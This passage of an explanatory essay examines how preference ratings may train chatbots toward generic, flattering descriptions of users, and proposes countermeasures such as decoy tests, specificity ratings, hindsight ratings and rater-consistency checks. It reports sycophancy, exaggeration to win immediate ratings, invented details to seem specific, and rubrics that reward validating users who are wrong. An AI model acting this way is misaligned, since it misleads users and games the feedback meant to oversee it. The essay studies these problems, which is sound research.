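Some evidence from older models supports the idea of collapse. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models often assigned more than 99% of the probability to the most common opinion on a question. But preference training is not the only possible cause. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's more recent experiment, writing became more predictable mainly when the models learned to imitate example answers. Answers can also become less varied without becoming less specific. A model that always gives the same good answer to one question has lost variety,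 but it is not generic unless it also gives the same advice to people with different problems.

### Rewards that pull the other way

A developer can offset much of the raters' bias by adding a second reward. If that reward favours specific replies by 0.15, the generic replies' advantage falls from 0.20 to 0.05, and training with a b of 0.1 raises their share from 20% to 29% instead of 65%. If it favours specific replies by 0.25, the generic replies' share falls to 13%. Training amplifies the difference between rewards, so a small correction can matter as much as a small bias. A second reward can also make the problem worse, as OpenAI thinks users' thumbs-up ratings may have done with GPT-4o.

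*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because asking raters which reply is better does not record whether they found their choice more useful or merely more agreeable. More comparisons would indeed only measure the 55% more precisely. But a developer can still offset the bias with a reward from another source, so the limits of preference data do not make sycophancy unavoidable.

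When a user asks for an account of their own character, there is no checkable answer to base that reward on, but developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt that an LLM judge applies. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some criteria are easy to check, such as whether the reply names exactly five artefacts from different cultures, and a vague reply would fail these. Others require that the reply "conveys a sense of intrigue and mystery" or uses engaging language, which again rewards the impression it makes.

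In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and still uses, a language model compares replies according to written principles, such as that an answer should be truthful. Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to use such feedback, since it need not inherit annotators' biases. But it may have biases of its own. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than preference data from models. Consistent bias affects training more than noise does. A judge that chose the generic reply 80% of the time would give it an advantage of 1.39, about seven times the advantage it would get from raters who chose it 55% of the time. A principle favouring specific replies would help only if the judge could recognise them, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found LLM judges too tolerant of vague answers.

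### How much current training rests on human approval

Human ratings were central to training when ChatGPT came out in 2022, but by Lambert's account in September 2026 they are only one part of it. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, from early 2025, relied instead on large-scale training with checkable rewards, and used preference-based reward models at the end to refine the model.

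Some developers now train separate specialist models, called teachers, and then have a single model learn from all of them. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 had nine teachers, while DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten. A bias in human ratings might reach the final model mainly through the teachers for conversation and writing. That would limit the bias's effect on code, but the final model would still learn from those teachers how to answer questions about a user's personality.

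Models also do much of the rating now, partly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while one from a model costs less than a cent. But he concludes that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data, which many companies consider an important technical advantage.

The laboratories' own documents confirm that training still uses preferences and human contributions, but give little detail. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", without specifying there whether people or models expressed the preferences. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 mentions information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", and OpenAI uses almost the same sentence for GPT-5.6. That description could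 cover ratings, example answers or ordinary conversations.

To apply the formula to one of these models, an outsider would need to know how often its raters chose generic replies over others of equal quality, how often the model wrote generic replies before preference training, and how strong the penalty was relative to the rewards. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

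## Which rating procedures could counter the bias?

Developers can use extra training pairs to teach a reward model to mark down vague replies, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, but only if they already know which replies are too vague. They cannot learn this from ordinary ratings of replies about a user's character, because a user who presses thumbs-up may mean that the reply fits them in particular, or only that it fits them, as it might fit many other people. A better procedure has to separate these two judgements.

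### Hiding whose reply it is

Researchers who test mediums face the same difficulty. In an experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, a sitter (the person receiving a reading) rated 82% of the mediums' statements "definitely correct". Wiseman and O'Keeffe (2001) objected that the experiment allowed biased judging and used an unsuitable control group. The 82% means little unless we know how many of the statements a stranger would have accepted.

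O'Keeffe and Wiseman (2005), in *Testing alleged mediumship*, devised a test that measures subjective validation. Jarrett (2005), in *Testing mediums*, describes how five mediums each gave an hour-long reading for each of five volunteers, called sitters. Mediums and sitters stayed in separate rooms and never met. Each sitter later read the statements from all 25 readings without knowing which came from their own. Every sitter had one reading a day for five days, so a remark about the day of the week could not reveal whose reading it was.

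The sitters rated each statement from 1 to 7. O'Keeffe and Wiseman checked whether readings scored higher with their intended sitters than with sitters matched at random. No medium did significantly better than chance, and neither did all five together (p = 0.63). Readings with more general statements got higher ratings from everyone, while highly specific statements got low ratings.

In 24 of the 25 cases, other sitters rated a reading higher than the intended sitter did. This is probably weaker evidence against the mediums than it sounds, because if it means that at least one of the four other sitters gave a higher rating, chance alone would produce about 20.

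Researchers with more favourable findings about mediums also use decoy readings. *Anomalous information reception by research mediums under blinded conditions II* covered 86 readings by 20 mediums. Sitters scored single items and whole readings, and chose between readings, without knowing which reading was theirs. Researchers on both sides of the dispute about mediums agree that sitters should not know whose reading they are judging.

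The psychologist Barry Beyerstein suggested a simpler test, quoted in the Skeptic's Dictionary entry *Forer effect* (Carroll, 2015). A character reader writes profiles of many clients, someone removes the names, and each client reads all the profiles and picks the one that fits best. If the profiles contain enough information about the people they describe, clients should pick their own more often than by chance. Carroll points out that this test still relies on clients' judgement, so it can guard against self-deception but cannot establish that a profile is accurate.

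A developer could run the same test on a chatbot. Suppose that 100 users each ask a model which habit most holds them back. Each user then sees five replies, one written for them and four written for other people who asked the same question, and tries to pick out their own. If the replies contain nothing particular to their readers, about 20 users will pick correctly. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, and chance would produce 28 or more correct picks only about 3% of the time.

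A model can pass this test even if most of its replies are generic. If a share f of users recognise their reply and the rest guess, the expected share of correct picks is f + 0.2(1 − f). With 100 users, 36 correct picks is four standard deviations above chance, but it implies that only 20% of users recognised their reply. If 10% recognised theirs, the expected number of correct picks would be 28, and the test would miss the effect nearly half the time.

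The five replies should be about equally long and equally favourable. Otherwise many users will pick the longest or kindest one, which makes it harder to detect whether anyone recognised their own. But a user may still pick the right reply because it is the only one general enough to fit. In this invented example, three users rate three replies from 1 to 7:

| Reply | Ines's rating | Tom's rating | Ravi's rating | Owner's rating minus the others' average |
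|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for Ines (generic) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Written for Tom (specific) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Written for Ravi (specific) | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |

Ines correctly picks her own reply, but Tom wrongly picks hers too, although his contains real information about him and hers is generic. Subtracting the other users' ratings, as in the last column, removes the generic reply's advantage. This requires people to rate the replies written for others as well as their own, as O'Keeffe and Wiseman's sitters did.

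The main drawback is reading time, since each user has to read five replies instead of one. Users must also let strangers read replies about them, and many would refuse.

### Decoys on the same topic

Researchers already use an automatic version of this test to evaluate personalised models. They replace a user's history with somebody else's and measure how much worse the model does. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. The study's model sorted news articles into 15 categories with the help of six articles from the same user's history.

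| History given to the model | Accuracy | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| A random other user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| Other users' articles, matched for category and similar in text | 78.4% | 0.9 |

Most of the apparent benefit of knowing the user came from knowing which topics to expect. The categories of the six articles, without their text, reproduced 86% of the gap between the user's own history and a random one. For users who were not in the training data, their own history had an advantage of only 0.65 points over a similar user's, and the true advantage could have been zero.

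In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small effect across six tasks, including writing headlines and paraphrasing tweets. On a scale where output based on the user's own records scored 100, quality fell to 99.1 when they substituted matching records from other people, and to 98.0 when they swapped the whole profile.

A decoy test of chatbot replies would have the same weakness unless the decoys were replies to people with similar problems, ages and circumstances. Someone who asked about a divorce could easily reject four replies about exam nerves, even if their own reply was generic.

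Another approach is to swap the profile given to the judge. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, had models answer real users' questions with and without a short profile of the user, including age group, education and how often they press thumbs-down. A reward model given no information about the user preferred the unpersonalised reply 62.5% of the time. When it was given the user's profile, this fell to 54.8%. A scrambled profile removed 57% of the shift, so that share depended on having the right profile, and the rest seems to have come from having any profile at all.

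These three experiments show how to choose decoys, but none asked users to pick out a chatbot's description of them from among decoys. That test is still only a proposal.

### Asking separately about specificity

A cheaper remedy is to ask raters directly whether a reply is specific. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google did this for Meena, an early chatbot, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). Crowd workers first judged whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. In the paper's example, when someone says they love tennis, the reply "That's nice" is not specific because it would suit "dozens of different contexts", while a reply about Roger Federer is.

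The researchers built GenericBot to show why they needed both questions. It answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers said that 70% of its replies made sense, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot. But they called none of GenericBot's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. If they had judged only whether replies made sense, they would have ranked GenericBot above DialoGPT.

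Raters found it harder to judge whether a reply was specific than whether it made sense. Pairs of crowd workers agreed about specificity 66% of the time and about sense 76% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.30 for specificity and 0.42 for sense. Disagreement adds noise to the ratings. A developer can reduce that noise by averaging over more raters, but averaging would not remove a bias the raters share.

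The question would need different wording for replies about a person. "You care deeply about fairness" may be specific to a conversation about a quarrel but still fit nearly everyone who has quarrelled. A better question might be "Of ten people who asked this, how many could have received the same reply?" When Greene asked his students, they could recognise that a Barnum description would fit their classmates. But students in Johnson's experiment underestimated how common traits were in others, so users' answers would probably be too low.

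To avoid relying on these estimates, a developer can ask users about each claim separately, as O'Keeffe and Wiseman did and as Poškus recommends alongside an overall rating. Users mark every claim in a reply true, false or uncertain, and so do people who see the same reply as a decoy. The share of decoy readers who mark a claim true is an estimate of its base rate.

Researchers could then turn these marks into a score. For example, a true claim could add log2(1 / base rate) bits and a false one nothing. A model that tells every user they are vegetarian, with a base rate of 5%, would gain 4.3 bits from one user in 20, or 0.2 bits per user on average, so it could raise its score by making as many wild guesses as possible. If each false claim subtracted one bit, the same guess would lose about 0.7 bits on average. With this penalty, telling everyone something that is true of 90% of people would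 gain only 0.04 bits on average.

Rating individual claims takes much longer than pressing thumbs-up, and some replies are hard to divide into claims. With only four decoy readers, the estimated base rates would also be rough. If none of the four accepted a claim, its base rate would be zero and its score infinite, so the developer would have to set a minimum base rate, such as 5%.

Chatbot researchers have asked raters about specificity for longer than they have used decoys, and they still ask people to judge separate qualities. In Liu and colleagues' blind comparisons, people preferred the new method's replies for matching the user's style in 60.3% to 61.3% of cases, and for being faithful to the task in 53.7% to 56.0%. A single overall rating would not have shown this difference. These raters judged writing rather than descriptions of themselves, so the comparison does not show that separate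 scales would reduce subjective validation.

### Rating after the outcome

Immediate ratings reward replies that raise people's hopes, so in *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues delayed the rating until the rater had seen an outcome. A language model played the customer, as in their other shopping experiments, but it learned whether a simulated purchase had met the customer's requirements before choosing between two assistants. The simulation could contain mistakes, but an assistant could not influence them by praising a product, so it had less to gain from exaggeration.

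The researchers then tested the trained assistants on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the assistant immediately. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Finally, buyers chose to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

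| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants' first ratings of the assistant trained on immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of their decisions. A company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant.

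This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the other procedures, because people used models trained in both ways. But the ratings used in training came from a language model, and the participants read prepared answers instead of chatting freely. The task also suited the method unusually well, because whether a television has 8K resolution is a yes-or-no question.

A description of someone's character has no outcome to check it against, and delaying the rating does not help by itself. A user who is told that they are self-critical will probably have new evidence for it a week later. A later rating is useful only if something could happen in the meantime to prove the reply wrong. Filing early would disprove "You will leave your tax return until the last weekend", but nothing the user does in that time would disprove "You sometimes put things off". A developer could therefore ask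 the model for a few predictions along with its description and have the user check them later.

Advice is easier to follow up. Someone who asked whether to confront their sister could report two weeks later what they did and whether they were glad of it. Many people would not respond, and those with good news might be more willing to. The developer should also keep the original rating, since many of Forer's students misremembered theirs after learning of the trick.

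### Checking the raters

Developers can also look for raters whose judgements are unreliable. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings that the same person gave to identical or similar material. In the PRISM dataset, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

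The researchers also studied PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing but were worded differently, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave the maximum of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency was not just random noise that would cancel out. This does not show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and such raters could explain part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters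 would produce a better reward model.

These checks require raters to judge some material twice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that repeating every item would be expensive, but argue that repeating even a small set can be informative.

Checking raters for consistency cannot expose an error that they all share. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may apply their interpretations consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding. Subjective validation is even harder to catch this way. Someone who accepts "You are critical of yourself" today will probably accept it next month, because it is true. If people who hesitate over Barnum statements change their answers more often, removing inconsistent raters might even increase the share of raters who readily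 accept such statements.

To find an error that raters share, a developer needs material whose quality it already knows. It could repeat Forer's experiment as a quality check by adding the same stock description to every user's set of replies. If users rate the description as highly as the replies written for them, their ratings contain little information about whether a reply is personal. Forer had to deceive his students, but a developer could tell users at the start that some replies were not written for them.

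### Other people, rubrics and warnings

Outside raters do not have the user's memories, so they cannot match a Barnum statement to them. However, they also cannot know whether a claim about the user is true, and in Numaya and colleagues' experiment their ratings agreed poorly with users'. Hong and colleagues had more encouraging results when they collected 800 cases in which a user of a Chinese AI assistant had preferred one reply to another, and asked ten annotators which reply was better. On average, the annotators picked the user's choice 83% of the time. However, human reviewers had already checked these cases, which may have removed the most ambiguous ones.

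Language models did much worse at this task. Eighteen general-purpose models matched the user's choice in only 55% to 65% of cases, though a model trained on users' choices reached 77%, or 82% when it also saw the user's profile. Asking a model to play the user may not help either. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 imitate participants in 29 tests of visual designs. The models' favourite design matched people's in 53% and 65% of tasks. The models' explanations tended to focus on generic qualities and overpraise the designs, which is a serious flaw in a judge meant to detect generic praise.

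Outside raters could judge how specific a reply is to its user, since this does not require private knowledge. They could read one reply alongside messages from five users and say which user it was for. If they could not tell, the reply would probably suit all five. Users' memories about themselves would not affect this test, and the user would separately judge whether the reply was true.

A rubric can specify what raters or LLM judges should look for, but a poorly written one can worsen the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for desirable qualities without mentioning sycophancy. Its rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and its rubric for social harmony rewarded those that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

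Bhattacharjee and colleagues used such rubrics to train versions of a small Llama model either to show or to avoid each of 20 qualities. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show a quality agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained to avoid it. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10, and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The researchers had chosen these qualities because they were likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the differences went in both directions.

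A rubric for penalizing generic replies should list things that a judge can check. These could include which of the user's messages supports each claim, and whether the reply would have to change if the user's circumstances were different. A criterion such as "shows deep insight into the user" would still reward the judge's impression of the reply.

Developers could also warn raters about the Barnum effect, which would cost almost nothing, but the evidence from psychology is discouraging. Johnson's students misjudged other people despite a warning, and many of the Fullerton students still gave high ratings after they had the chance to check whether the description changed. A rating page that shows the notes the model used beside its reply might work better, since Willison lost the illusion when he saw how little ChatGPT had stored about him. No published study seems to have tested either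 measure on ratings of chatbot replies.

### How rewarding specificity could backfire

Any reward for specificity has to come with a penalty for false claims, because the easiest way for a model to sound specific is to invent something. The specific reply in the Meena researchers' tennis example begins "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!", although a chatbot does not watch tennis. Someone who knows the facts has to check the claims, since an outsider cannot tell when a detail about a stranger is false.

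Using a decoy test directly as a reward would also encourage a model to include personal information where it does not belong. For example, users would easily recognise a reply about dinner recipes that mentioned their recent miscarriage. A developer should therefore remove such clues before the test or keep the results out of training.

Using more personal information does not reliably improve replies. Liu and colleagues got the best output when they gave the model five of the user's records. With ten records, overall quality was slightly lower, and the share of cases in which the records did harm rose from 23% to 32%. In Hong and colleagues' study, the reward model scored the personalised reply higher in only 45% of comparisons overall.

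Personal information can also increase sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were invented, but the result suggests that developers who reward personalisation should also measure sycophancy.

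Finally, a model might withhold reassurance for being too general. The man who felt relieved after his mother's death wanted to hear that many carers feel the same, and a reply written only for him would not have told him that. Ordinary conversation is often general too. In the Meena study, people's replies made sense 97% of the time and averaged 86% across the scales for sense and specificity, which implies that only about 75% were specific. Raters should therefore be able to mark a general answer as the right one.

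### A proposed protocol

The proposed protocol below combines these procedures. Its numbers are a starting point for a trial. It applies to questions that ask for insight into the user, not to requests for comfort or facts.

1. The developer recruits 100 volunteers who agree to let strangers read replies about them, and sorts them into 20 groups of five people with similar ages, jobs and concerns. Everyone in a group asks the same question, such as "What tends to hold me back at work?", and gives the model ten past messages of their choice.

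2. The model writes a reply to each person, including two predictions that could turn out to be wrong within two weeks. An editor removes names and anything the person had stated outright, so that only the model's inferences remain, and cuts the replies to a similar length. Outsiders rate how favourable each reply is, and the editor regroups people whose replies differ too much.

3. Each volunteer reads all five replies from their group in random order, without knowing which is theirs. They mark every claim true, false or uncertain, then rate the reply's accuracy, its usefulness and how many of ten similar people it would fit. After reading all five, they pick the one they think the model wrote for them.

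4. The developer counts the correct picks, with 20 expected by chance. Because everyone in a group sees the same five replies, their picks are not fully independent. The developer should therefore compare the result with random reassignments of replies within each group, as O'Keeffe and Wiseman did with readings, instead of relying on the standard deviation of 4. It also subtracts the other four people's average accuracy rating of each reply from the rating by the person it was written for.

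5. Two weeks later, the volunteers check the predictions written for them and say whether they acted on the reply and were glad they did. They also rate two of the earlier replies again, along with a stock Barnum description. The repeated ratings measure consistency, and the stock description shows how high a rating a reply can get without any information about the reader.

6. The developer also has 100 new people from the same population put the same questions to the model. Each of them sees only the reply about themselves and gives it an ordinary thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Outsiders rate how favourable and how general the replies in both groups are. If favourable or general replies win more approval from the new group but do no better against decoys in the first one, the developer lowers the weight of thumbs-up ratings for such questions.

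7. After further training, the developer repeats the test with new volunteers and checks for false claims, unwanted personal details and sycophancy. It never uses the decoy scores themselves as a reward, so the model has no direct incentive to plant clues.

The first round requires 500 readings, which would take volunteers about 33 hours in total at four minutes each. That is little time for a company that buys thousands of human preferences. It would probably be harder to find groups of five people who are similar enough and willing to read about one another.
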